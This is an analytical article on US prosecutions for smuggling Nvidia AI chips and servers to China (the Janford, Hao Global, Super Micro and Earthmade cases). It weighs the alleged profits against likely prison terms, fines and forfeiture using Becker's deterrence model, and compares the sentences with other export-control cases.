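In Becker's model, prison alone would deter a person certain of being caught only if they would pay more than these amounts to avoid each day inside. Someone who put the chance at one in three would have to be willing to pay more than three times as much. By comparison, the median full-time worker in the United States earns roughly $170 per calendar day. Most people would want a good deal more than their wages to go to prison, but it is hard to say whether they would want ten or twenty times as much.

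The percentages are guesses, and smugglers themselves may expect more. In a separate case, prosecutors allege that Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive from New York, wrote to a business partner in March 2024 that the trade brought millions in profit per order, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. (Kelly was drafting a sales pitch, and the two orders that prosecutors describe both fell through.)

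Forfeiture of the gross proceeds could reverse the result, since $20 million of sales is five to twenty times the profit in the table. But a small company that buys chips with its customers' money will have spent most of it on chips, so there may be little left to collect. No fine or forfeiture order in the ALX case is publicly known.

### Janford Realtor

In the Tampa indictment, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li controlled Janford Realtor, a company that never took part in a property deal, and used it as a front to buy chips. They also allege that Brian Raymond supplied some of the chips through an electronics company in Alabama, and that Jing Chen, who was in the United States on a student visa, joined the conspiracy.

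The U.S. Department of Justice lists 12 counts against Raymond and four each against Li and Chen. The maximum terms add up to 230 years for Raymond and 70 for each of the other two, but the guideline range for a first offender who pleads guilty to such charges is about 46 to 57 months. These defendants could also make the argument about regional stability.

The alleged scheme involved four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, a shipment of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and a shipment of 50 H200s. Maruccia writes in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the H200s reached China, but according to the indictment they never did.

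The Janford case is far smaller than the other recent prosecutions. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) totals four federal cases since November 2025 at about $974 million, of which Janford accounts for $3.89 million. The total mixes measures, since the Janford figure is for wire transfers and the others are mostly for goods.

The conspirators allegedly received the $3.89 million from China to fund the scheme, so it had to cover the cost of the chips. At $10,000 each, the usual price in 2023, 400 A100s would have cost about $4 million, slightly more than the wire transfers totaled. The ring must have paid less than that (the A100 was four years old by late 2024) or received money not included in the indictment. Either way, the profit was probably only a small part of the $3.89 million.

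Maruccia reports that Raymond allegedly received $2 million from Janford. If that money came from the wires, about $1.9 million was left for other suppliers, freight, and Ho, Li and Chen. If the three had split all of it equally, each would have received about $630,000. Their real shares must have been smaller, unless they had other income from the scheme.

Of the four, Raymond seems to have had the most to lose. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes him as the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips. At an assumed margin of 10 per cent, he would have made $200,000 on sales of $2 million, but a court could order him to forfeit the full $2 million. A conviction could also end his legitimate business. He had claimed a new job as chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI cloud company, but after the charges Corvex said it employed nobody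 by that name.

The others may have to forfeit less. In *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017), a drug case, the Supreme Court held that defendants forfeit only property they personally obtained, so a court cannot make one conspirator pay for what another received. Defence lawyers will presumably argue that the same limit applies under ECRA. If it does, someone who took a small fee for helping would forfeit only that fee.

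### Who pays for the 50 H200s

At Chinese prices in spring 2025, the 50 H200s the government wants forfeited were worth about $1.6 million, or 40 per cent of the money the ring allegedly received.

Who bears that loss depends on who paid for the H200s. The wires from China funded the purchases, so the Chinese buyers may have paid in advance and lost their money. In that case, the seizure cost the ring only its profit on the sale, plus whatever the buyers could recover from the ring. If the ring had used its own money, the loss could have wiped out its profit on the 400 A100s.

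Law enforcement stopped two of the four shipments, but only after the first two had gone through with all 400 A100s. That 50 per cent rate is well above the 23 per cent at which a smuggler who owns the goods and sells at a 30 per cent premium would break even. But one prosecuted case is weak evidence about smuggling in general, because rings that never lose a shipment are less likely to end up in court.

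### Where the Tampa case stands

In May 2026, Gerut still described the Tampa case as allegations and wrote that the government was seeking the H200s. Dennis's article of 29 November describes the charges but no later outcome for Ho, Raymond, Li or Chen. The court docket may contain more, since a defendant can plead guilty without press coverage.

*Four arrested in scheme to smuggle AI chips to China* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that the defendants were held without bond after their arrests. Any defendant who has remained in custody since 19 November 2025 had been held for more than 380 days by early December 2026, longer than the 312 days normally served on a sentence of a year and a day. A court would deduct that time from any prison term, but an acquitted defendant could not recover it.

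| | ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Janford Realtor, Tampa |
|---|---|---|
| Goods allegedly exported | At least 21 shipments; chips worth tens of millions of dollars | 400 A100s |
| Money allegedly received | At least $1m; full total unknown | More than $3.89m |
| Goods stopped or seized | No chips announced as seized | 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers stopped |
| Forfeiture | No known order | Government seeks 50 H200s; no known order |
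| Prison | 12 months and a day for one person, if the June sentence belongs to this case | No known sentence |

The ring that allegedly moved more goods seems to have lost fewer of them. The difference in prison terms means less, because the Tampa case may be at an earlier stage.

The sums in both cases look small next to current prices. If a B300 server brings a net profit of $1 million to $1.9 million, as the December quotes imply, selling two to four of them would earn as much as the Tampa ring allegedly received in total. The sentencing guideline range for exporting those servers would be no higher than for exporting 400 ageing A100s.

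## The Houston case: $160 million in chips and $50 million seized

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that bought Nvidia chips in the United States and sent them to China. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty two months earlier. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, one of the smuggled models (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026). By early December 2026 no sentence for Hsu, no forfeiture order and no new trial date had become public.

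### What Hao Global bought

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it idle until October 2024, when it began operating from a vacant office suite and buying chips, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. It bought them from Lenovo, the computer maker. The Wire China reports that Hsu lied to Lenovo about who the customers were, and that nothing in the court documents indicates Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

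The first order was for $10.8 million worth of baseboards, 60 circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November 2024 a courier flew the boards to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

In January 2025 Hsu ordered another 300 baseboards for $55.6 million. This time the buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company that a Shenzhen firm called Shengda appears to control. On 24 February BIS agents in Atlanta stopped the first instalment of 32 boards, worth about $5.9 million at the order's average price. Eighteen days later Hao Global arranged for more chips to leave Lenovo's distribution centre, and they went to a warehouse in New York.

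Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips but paid only $53 million, so about two thirds of the headline figure was never paid. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, a BIS agent's affidavit against Yuan, says Hao Global purchased at least $60 million worth. Depending on which total is right, about 6 to 17 per cent of what the company bought did not reach China. The Atlanta shipment could account for most of that.

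### What agents seized

Most of the seized property whose origin is publicly known came from a warehouse in New Jersey. Agents heard about the goods there on 10 May 2025. Two days later, an undercover agent watched workers cover Nvidia's labels with ones for "Sandkyan", a brand that doesn't seem to exist. In *Criminal Complaint*, the affidavit against Gong, O'Neill (2025) alleges that Gong hired the workers and told them where to go. One worker said he had done four or five such jobs.

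BIS removed the goods on 13 May. According to Fox, the intended recipients thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered $1 million for their return. Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of Asiacom, a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly helped arrange for six inspectors to check the boxes first. After the inspection, the $1 million arrived in a bank account that the government had set up. When three lorries came for the goods the next morning, BIS openly detained the goods.

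| Property | Date (2025) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 32 baseboards, Atlanta | 24 February | about $5.9m, estimated from the order price |
| Baseboards, servers and chips, New Jersey | 13 May | about $30.3m |
| Ransom payment | 27 May | $1.0m |
| 85 A100 chips booked for a flight to Taiwan | 6 June | about $0.7m |
| Total | | about $37.9m |

The announced total is more than $50 million, so at least $12 million came from seizures that the complaints don't describe. (The 85 A100s work out at $7,800 each. At that price the 400 A100s in the Tampa case would have cost $3.1 million, which is less than the $3.89 million that the ring allegedly received from China.)

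The $160 million covers only Hsu's orders, paid for or not, while the $50 million covers seizures across the whole investigation. Dividing the second by the first gives nearly a third, but that isn't the share of chips that agents caught. An invoice in the New Jersey warehouse named an Australian purchaser, and two shipping documents named a seller in Massachusetts. Some of the goods in the warehouse may have been Hsu's, but most can't have been if $50 million of the chips he paid for reached China.

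### Whose money was lost

Hsu seems to have had little of his own money at risk. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on the $55.6 million order. Over the whole scheme, Hao Global received more than $50 million from China and paid Lenovo $53 million. If Fortune Global also paid for the 32 boards in Atlanta, the seizure cost it about $5.9 million and Hsu a commission.

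The customers probably bore the loss in New Jersey too, since their side offered the ransom. The offer was about 3 per cent of the goods' value, a reasonable price for getting them back from a thief. According to a planning document that Fox describes, 100 of the H200 chips belonged to "another owner", so at least two buyers probably lost chips in the raid.

The seizures deterred some people but not others. Hsu changed his route after the Atlanta seizure and carried on. In June, after BIS stopped the 85 A100s, a senior Asiacom employee allegedly left Yuan a voice message calling the matter "too risky". A week later, an employee of the Shenzhen firm was still trying to get those chips released. Asiacom had a legitimate business to lose and, as far as the complaint shows, had not invested money in the chips, which may be why its people gave up first.

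If one network had owned all the goods, the New Jersey raid alone could have wiped out its profit. The next table assumes that such a network delivered chips that cost it $50 million and lost chips that cost it $30.3 million, or $50 million in the last column. The gains are before paying for freight, bribes and middlemen. The first two rows roughly cover the range of premiums on H200 and B200 servers in 2025, and the other two use B300 prices from autumn 2026 after Chinese tax.

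| Premium over the US price | Gain on goods delivered | After losing $30.3m | After losing $50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5m | −$25m | −$45m |
| 50% | $25m | −$5m | −$25m |
| 147% (contract of September 2026) | $74m | $43m | $24m |
| 382% (quotes of December 2026) | $191m | $161m | $141m |

At 2025 premiums, a network that lost this much would have been better off not smuggling. At the September 2026 contract price, it could lose half its goods and still make $24 million before other costs. The last row is less certain because it assumes about 90 servers would sell at prices few buyers are known to have paid.

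### A fine of twice the gross gain

Hao Global faces probation and a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Prosecutors haven't published a figure for the gain, and the statute doesn't define "gross gain". If it means everything the company received from China, the maximum fine is over $100 million. If it means what was left after paying Lenovo, the maximum is far smaller. For example, a 5 per cent commission on $53 million of chips would be $2.65 million, making the maximum fine $5.3 million.

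The difference may not matter in practice. The company sent nearly all the money it received to Lenovo, and it is unlikely to own much else because it had been dormant for ten years. Economists call an offender that cannot pay its fine judgment-proof. Raising a fine beyond what the offender can pay adds nothing to the punishment, so in Becker's formula the fine should count only up to the value of the company's assets, which could be close to zero. Probation is also a light burden because the company has no business to supervise.

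Closing the company wouldn't free Hsu from the case, because he is a defendant too. A court can't normally make an owner pay a company's fine, but it can order Hsu to forfeit what he personally obtained. Since he owned the company that received the wires, prosecutors could argue that he obtained the full $50 million, even though he passed most of it on. If the court agreed, he could owe money for the rest of his life, but the government could collect only what he has.

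### Hsu's sentence

Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison for smuggling, half the ECRA maximum. Covering Katy News also reports a second charge with a five-year maximum, which matches the offence of filing false export information. The guideline range for a first offender who pleads guilty is only 37 to 46 months, or 70 to 87 months if the judge finds that Hsu led a group of five or more people. He has agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could reduce his sentence further.

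The court had scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. The Wire China described the guilty plea on 1 March without mentioning a sentence, so the judge may have postponed the hearing. Courts often wait to sentence cooperating defendants until after the trial where they may testify, and the trial of Gong and Yuan has no known date. Hsu was free on bond when the case became public.

If he earned a 5 per cent commission and receives 40 months, he would serve about 34 months with full credit for good conduct. The commission would then work out to roughly $2,600 for each day in prison, near the middle of the range for the Los Angeles ring. The commission is a guess, however, and he could forfeit all of it.

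Hsu, a naturalised US citizen, was warned in his plea agreement that he could lose his citizenship and be deported, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. But the government can't normally revoke citizenship for a crime committed after naturalisation. It would usually have to show that he obtained citizenship unlawfully, for instance by lying in his application. His risk of deportation is therefore probably smaller than that of the permanent resident charged in Los Angeles.

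### The case against Gong and Yuan

Gong faces up to 10 years for conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan up to 20 for conspiring to violate ECRA. A jury in Houston was due to hear the case from 15 June 2026.

Earlier that month Judge Kenneth Hoyt had ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House papers on chip sales to China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The duty to disclose evidence normally covers prosecutors and the investigators who work with them. Hoyt reasoned that the president is part of the prosecution because he belongs to the same branch of government as the prosecutors. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they didn't hand over the papers. The Justice Department replied that the papers were privileged.

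Late on 15 June, Hoyt withdrew his demand for White House records in one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He accepted that prosecutors had met their obligations without the records.

No later ruling can be clearly tied to this case. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* mentioned a decision "excluding key evidence" in one of the five chip prosecutions it covered, but did not identify which one. Houston was among the five. If the decision was in the Houston case, Gong or Yuan may be less likely to be convicted. Hsu's guilty plea would presumably stand either way.

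After a conviction, Yuan's lawyers could argue for a starting level of 14, an argument also available to the Los Angeles defendants, because both affidavits list only regional stability and anti-terrorism as reasons for controlling H100s and H200s. For a defendant convicted at trial who had no criminal record and no leading role, the range would then be 10 to 16 months instead of 51 to 63.

### Smuggling a chip that the government later agreed to sell

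Trump's decision would let Nvidia sell H200s to vetted Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. On the same day, Houston prosecutors described exports of H100s and H200s to China as "strictly prohibited". Hsu's second order was for 2,400 chips, of which 1,600 were H200s.

Lawyers for one of the two defendants have argued that the White House papers might help prove their client's innocence. Prosecutors answer that nobody had licensed the chips when the alleged smuggling took place. On guilt, the prosecutors have the better argument. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), a wartime price-control case, the Supreme Court held that the government could prosecute violations of a regulation it had since revoked. The H200 decision didn't even revoke the requirement for approval. It's also hard to see how a decision in December 2025 could show what the defendants believed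 the previous May.

The decision matters more for punishment. It doesn't change the guideline score, but a judge must also consider how serious the offence was, and the defence can fairly argue that the government has put a price on the same exports. At a quarter of revenue, that price would be $12.5 million on $50 million of chips. On that view, the smuggling was closer to evading a levy than to arming an adversary. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was sending "mixed messages" about how much these controls matter.

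Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staff member, argued to CyberScoop that smugglers should still be punished because chips sold on the black market go to unknown users and nobody is accountable for what happens to them. Her argument is good when the buyers would have failed the vetting, but weaker when the buyer is an ordinary Chinese company that would have passed. Hsu's buyers hid behind intermediaries in several countries, so a judge may not be able to tell which kind they were.

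The policy change therefore gives a judge some reason for leniency over H200s, though probably not enough to excuse false paperwork on this scale. It gives no reason for leniency over B300s, which Trump's decision did not cover. But someone smuggling B300s today may hope that the US government will approve them too before any trial, since Trump's announcement came only seven months after Hsu's last exports.

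## The Super Micro and Earthmade cases: schemes worth hundreds of millions of dollars

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates. They allege that the three men directed a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, and that at least $510 million of these went to China over a few weeks in 2025. In October agents in California arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small firm called Earthmade Computer, in a case involving more than $300 million worth of servers.

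No court has sentenced anyone in either case. The guideline ranges run from about four years, for a broker who pleads guilty, to more than 15 for a leader convicted at trial. Courts may be able to collect far less than the headline figures.

### $2.5 billion bought, $510 million diverted

The Southeast Asian company, "Company-1" in the indictment, spent the $2.5 billion on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have put a value on only part of what reached China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, servers worth at least $510 million, about a fifth of the total, went there between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. The government may believe that most of the servers reached China, since an FBI official spoke of a conspiracy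 to sell "billions of dollars' worth" of them to Chinese buyers.

In an August 2025 audit, Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers in Company-1's possession, EconoTimes reports, and prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas. If all 2,107 were replicas and the real machines cost about $300,000 each, roughly the American price of an eight-chip B200 server that summer, the missing servers were worth about $630 million.

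The trade had grown quickly. Company-1 brought Super Micro $99.7 million in one fiscal quarter of 2024, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*. A year later, about five times as much allegedly went to China in roughly three weeks. A US rule requiring licences for advanced chips in most of the world was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, which may explain the hurry. (The government dropped it two days before.)

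Super Micro's compliance team had noticed the growth and put holds on shipments. Liaw and Steven Chang, who managed the Taiwan office, allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space, according to the summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Outsiders have found it harder to get past compliance checks. The ring that allegedly included Matthew Kelly, the New York marketing executive, ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but a company's compliance controls stopped the order, Gerut reports.

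In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own inspector. Security cameras allegedly filmed Willy Sun, a broker, and another man using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. EconoTimes reports that Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant at Company-1's law firm.

### One guilty plea, one trial and one fugitive

Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is free on a $5 million bond.

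Sun pleaded guilty on Thursday 8 October to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the three in the March indictment. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* cites a filing that 林's *美國起訴超微電腦聯合創辦人 承包商認罪曾走私Nvidia晶片到中國* dates to 9 October.

EconoTimes instead refers to a plea agreement of 12 November. But Tom's Hardware reports in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* that Sun's October plea was already part of an agreement with prosecutors. The November date is therefore probably when the document was filed or released, though it could be wrong.

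Both outlets give 8 September 2027 as the date of Sun's sentencing. Only EconoTimes reports that two accounts at Taishin Bank, a Taiwanese bank, are frozen and that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. Neither detail is confirmed by Reuters or a published court order. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer argued that the company's response could produce evidence for the defence. The trial may have moved again, since 3 May is a Monday and trials often begin on Mondays, but the date could also be for a hearing.

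### Earthmade

Earthmade is a privately held reseller in City of Industry, a suburb of Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others used the company in 2023 and 2024 to buy restricted servers, telling the manufacturers that the customers were outside China. They then allegedly shipped the servers to Malaysia and Singapore, and from there to China.

According to the indictment, as described in Kovar's (2026) *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. The rest of the $300 million may have come in 2023 or from other customers. As in the Super Micro case, the larger figure is the value of the goods.

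One order shows how the business allegedly worked. In January 2024 Lui emailed a co-conspirator that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers. He attached a form in which the company acknowledged it could not pass them on to restricted destinations, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). Later that month he ordered 27 of the servers for about $7.6 million. A co-conspirator eventually told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. The form could make it hard for Lui to claim at trial that he didn't know the rules.

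At that price, $282,000 a server, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 machines.

An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). If prosecutors prove that, a judge would probably treat the offence as more serious than a sale to an ordinary Chinese company.

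### Possible prison terms

The statutory maximums add up to 30 years for Liaw. For Lui, they add up to 50 years, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. The guideline ranges are much lower and depend mostly on each defendant's role, conduct and plea.

Two adjustments that did not come up in the smaller cases could matter here. Obstructing the investigation adds two levels, and so does abusing a position of trust, which might cover a director who uses his authority to get around his own company's controls. The table shows some possible results, all starting from level 26.

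| Defendant | Assumptions | Offence level | Guideline range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Guilty plea, first offender, obstruction | 26 + 2 − 3 − 2 = 23 | 46–57 |
| Lui | Guilty plea, first offender, laundering | 26 + 2 − 3 − 2 = 23 | 46–57 |
| Lui | Convicted at trial as leader of five or more | 26 + 4 = 30 | 97–121 |
| Liaw | Convicted at trial as leader of five or more | 26 + 4 = 30 | 97–121 |
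| Liaw | The same, with obstruction and abuse of trust | 26 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 34 | 151–188 |

If a judge accepted the argument for level 14, the guideline range would fall from 97–121 months to 27–33 months. A judge could also impose a longer sentence than the guidelines recommend. The export conspiracy count alone allows up to 240 months, and prosecutors could reasonably argue that the guidelines did not anticipate a scheme of this size.

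Liaw was 71 when agents arrested him. With full credit for good conduct, he would serve about seven years of a 97-month sentence and be close to 80 on release. That may be most of his remaining healthy life, so the penalty in Becker's formula is probably larger for him than for a 38-year-old like Lui. Judges often give older defendants shorter terms, which would offset some of the difference.

### What the courts could take

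Company-1's money went to Super Micro, which is not a defendant. In *Honeycutt*, the Supreme Court held that defendants in drug cases forfeit only what they personally obtained. If the same rule applies here, a court could not make Liaw forfeit $2.5 billion or even $510 million, but it could take any pay or bonuses he received because of the illegal sales. Prosecutors haven't announced a figure for that pay.

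His larger incentive may have been his shares. Liaw controlled $464 million worth of Super Micro stock at the time of his arrest, according to The Stack's *The SVP, the hairdryer and the $2.5 billion*. Every 1 per cent on the share price was therefore worth $4.6 million to him. Prosecutors could try to claim part of that as proceeds, but they would have to show how much of the price was due to sales to Company-1. (Any fall in the shares after his arrest would also count as a loss, though no court imposed it.)

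A fine may work better. The rule that allows a fine of twice the gross gain covers gain to "any person", so a court might count other people's gains as well as the defendant's. At premiums of 10 to 50 per cent, about the range for H200 and B200 servers in 2025, the servers diverted that spring would have sold for $51 million to $255 million more than their American price. Twice that is $102 million to $510 million. Liaw, unlike the shell companies in other cases, could pay at least the lower amount. But the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that a jury must find the facts that raise a maximum fine, so prosecutors would have to prove the gain at trial.

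Lui, like Hsu in Houston, owns the company that received the money, so prosecutors could argue that the whole $176 million was his. However, most of it presumably went to server manufacturers. At an assumed margin of 5 per cent, his profit would have been $8.8 million, and an order for the full $176 million would be 20 times that.

| Defendant | Money or goods moved | What a court could most plausibly forfeit | Property known to be held |
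|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw | $510m of servers diverted, $2.5bn bought | Pay and bonuses from illegal sales | None announced |
| Sun | The same | His fees as a broker | Two frozen accounts, balances unknown |
| Lui | More than $300m of servers | Up to $176m | None announced |

The government may be able to collect the most money from Super Micro itself. In a civil case, a company is usually liable for what its employees do on the job, and the maximum penalty on $510 million of sales would be about $1 billion. BIS has not announced any such case, and Super Micro describes itself as a victim. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the board's inquiry found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

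BIS does collect large sums from established companies. Gerut reported in May that BIS's semiconductor penalties and related forfeitures totaled nearly $420 million over the previous 12 months. Applied Materials and Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, account for $347 million of that.

### How cooperation shortens a term

Cooperating can reduce a defendant's sentence beyond the reduction for pleading guilty. If a defendant gives substantial help against someone else, prosecutors can file a motion that allows the judge to go below the guideline range. The judge decides how far below by weighing how useful, truthful and prompt the help was, without a set formula. Across federal crimes, the typical reduction is around half, but it varies a great deal between courts.

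EconoTimes reports that Sun's agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. According to Tom's Hardware, the terms of any cooperation were still undisclosed in October. His sentencing comes four months after Liaw's reported court date, which is consistent with cooperation.

If Sun received half of 46 months, he would serve a little under 20 months with full credit for good conduct. His sentence could be much shorter. In the fraud case over the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, heard in the same Manhattan court, Sam Bankman-Fried received 25 years after a trial. Caroline Ellison, who testified against him, received two years, and two other cooperating executives received no further time in custody. But Sun's months of home detention in New York will not count towards a prison term, because federal law gives credit only for time in official custody.

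Companies can trade help for leniency too. In 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC promised substantial assistance against the Chinese company Fujian Jinhua in a trade-secrets case. Prosecutors dropped charges of economic espionage and conspiracy, and UMC pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and paid $60 million, according to Taipei Times' *UMC agrees deal that helps US pursue Chinese firm* (2020). A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024, after UMC had already received leniency.

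When a defendant cooperates with prosecutors, deterrence weakens because their own punishment is lower, but it also strengthens because everyone they can identify is more likely to be convicted. Sun allegedly worked with both Liaw and Chang, so his testimony could matter a good deal to Liaw, who may argue that he didn't know where the servers went. An alleged ringleader has less to offer prosecutors, who mostly want help against people higher up.

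### Years between profit and punishment

The Super Micro conspiracy allegedly began around October 2023. Sun's sentencing, if it happens as planned, will come almost four years after that and more than two years after the $510 million of servers went to China. In the Earthmade case, Lui was arrested 33 months after the order for 27 servers, and he has not yet gone to trial.

David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates who defends companies in investigations, told Gerut that most export cases take years to develop and that those now under investigation probably won't produce charges for several more. The Super Micro investigation is still open. In recent weeks prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia and sought its records on the alleged diversion of Super Micro's products, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

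Becker's formula treats the gain and the punishment as if they arrived together. To allow for the wait, split C into the immediate loss S, such as a seized server, and the later cost of prison F. If prison comes t years later and the offender discounts the future at a rate r, the condition for deterrence becomes

p × (S + F ÷ (1 + r)^t) > G

In the earlier example, a smuggler buys a server for 100, sells it for 130, and would pay 200 to avoid a prison term. With no delay, the break-even rate was about 9 per cent. A four-year delay raises it to about 11 per cent at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, and to about 14 per cent at 25 per cent. The delay weakens the threat of prison without removing it, and has no effect on the loss of the server.

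The bigger problem with delay is probably that a smuggling ring can keep selling chips and move its money in the meantime. But waiting is hard on people who have already been arrested. Whatever the verdict, Liaw has to comply with his bond conditions and pay lawyers until at least the spring of 2027.

### Who gained and who was within reach

Super Micro presumably sold its servers to Company-1 at about its usual price. If so, the premium of $51 million to $255 million on the diverted servers went to Company-1, the brokers and whoever made the final sale in China. Agents are known to have arrested only one of them, Sun. Prosecutors haven't announced charges against Company-1's executives or the second man in the hair-dryer footage.

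The buyers have the servers, but the Justice Department has not publicly identified any of them. Tom's Hardware names Alibaba as the recipient, but Alibaba denies this.

Whether a defendant was arrested depended largely on where he was. Liaw lived in Fremont, California, and agents caught Sun, a Taiwanese citizen, because he was in the state. Chang stayed in Taiwan, which, like China, has no extradition treaty with the United States, although Taiwan has opened its own cases over Super Micro servers. Malaysia and Thailand do have such treaties, so intermediaries there could be extradited, but an extradition request can add years to a case.

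Lui was the easiest for US authorities to reach because he lived and worked in Los Angeles County, but he probably didn't gain the most. Evidence from a trader in 2024 put prices in China at about $50,000 a chip. Earthmade's order for 27 servers works out at about $35,000 a chip if each server had eight. If the chips were comparable, the premium was around 40 per cent, or roughly $125 million on $300 million of servers. A 5 per cent reseller's margin would have given Lui at most $15 million of that premium.

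That is still a lot of money for the risk. If Lui made $15 million, kept it and served a 46-month sentence with full credit for good conduct, he would have earned about $12,600 for each day in prison, nearly five times the estimate for Hsu in Houston. If he were convicted at trial and the court found him to be a leader, a 97-month sentence would reduce that to about $6,000 a day. A forfeiture order could take the full $15 million if the money is still in America.

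## Sentences for smuggling other dual-use goods

The average federal sentence for violating export controls was 23 months in the year to September 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *National Defense Offenses*. The Commission reported an average of 16 months for the year before. The only known American sentence for smuggling AI chips, a year and a day, is shorter than both averages but not unusually short.

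The chip cases involve unusually large sums. Exporters of other dual-use goods have typically gone to prison over goods worth between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars. Chip smugglers probably face prison sentences of ordinary length, but those sentences are very short for the value of the goods.

### Fifteen sentences

Yi-Chi Shih's case has the most in common with the AI chip prosecutions. Shih used money from China to pay an American manufacturer for microwave chips, while an associate posed as a domestic customer. Shih intended the chips for AVIC 607, a state-owned Chinese organisation, and such chips go into missiles, fighter jets and radar, according to the Justice Department's *Engineer Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Prison*. After a seven-week trial, he received 63 months in prison, a $300,000 fine and an order to pay the tax authorities $362,698. Kiet Mai, an associate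 who may or may not be the one who posed as a customer, pleaded guilty to smuggling and received 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine.

The trial judge threw out the jury's verdict against Shih on the main export count, finding that prosecutors hadn't shown the chips needed a licence, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Shih's term rose to 85 months only after an appeals court restored the verdict.

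Shenghua Wen received 96 months, the longest term in the table below. Wen, a Chinese citizen living in California, sent at least three containers of firearms towards North Korea, one of them declared as a refrigerator. He also obtained a device for identifying chemical threats and a receiver for detecting hidden transmissions. North Korean officials directed the purchases and wired him about $2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Acting at North Korea’s Direction to Export Firearms*. He spent much of that money on the goods, so his profit was smaller.

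The other 12 defendants sold or tried to sell to Russia. Bence Horvath bought 200 military-grade radios, but customs officers stopped them on the way. He received 31 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Hungarian-Spanish Citizen Sentenced in Scheme to Export U.S. Military-Grade Radios* (2025).

Oleg Nayandin and Vitaliy Borisenko ran Eleview, a freight company in Virginia with a website where Russians could order American goods. They made about 158 illegal shipments through Turkey, Finland and Kazakhstan. The parcels for Finland already carried Russian postal tracking labels, according to the Justice Department's *Virginia company, owner, and senior employee sentenced*. Nayandin received three years and Borisenko one. (If Borisenko's term is exactly 12 months, he will probably spend longer inside than the chip smuggler with the extra day.)

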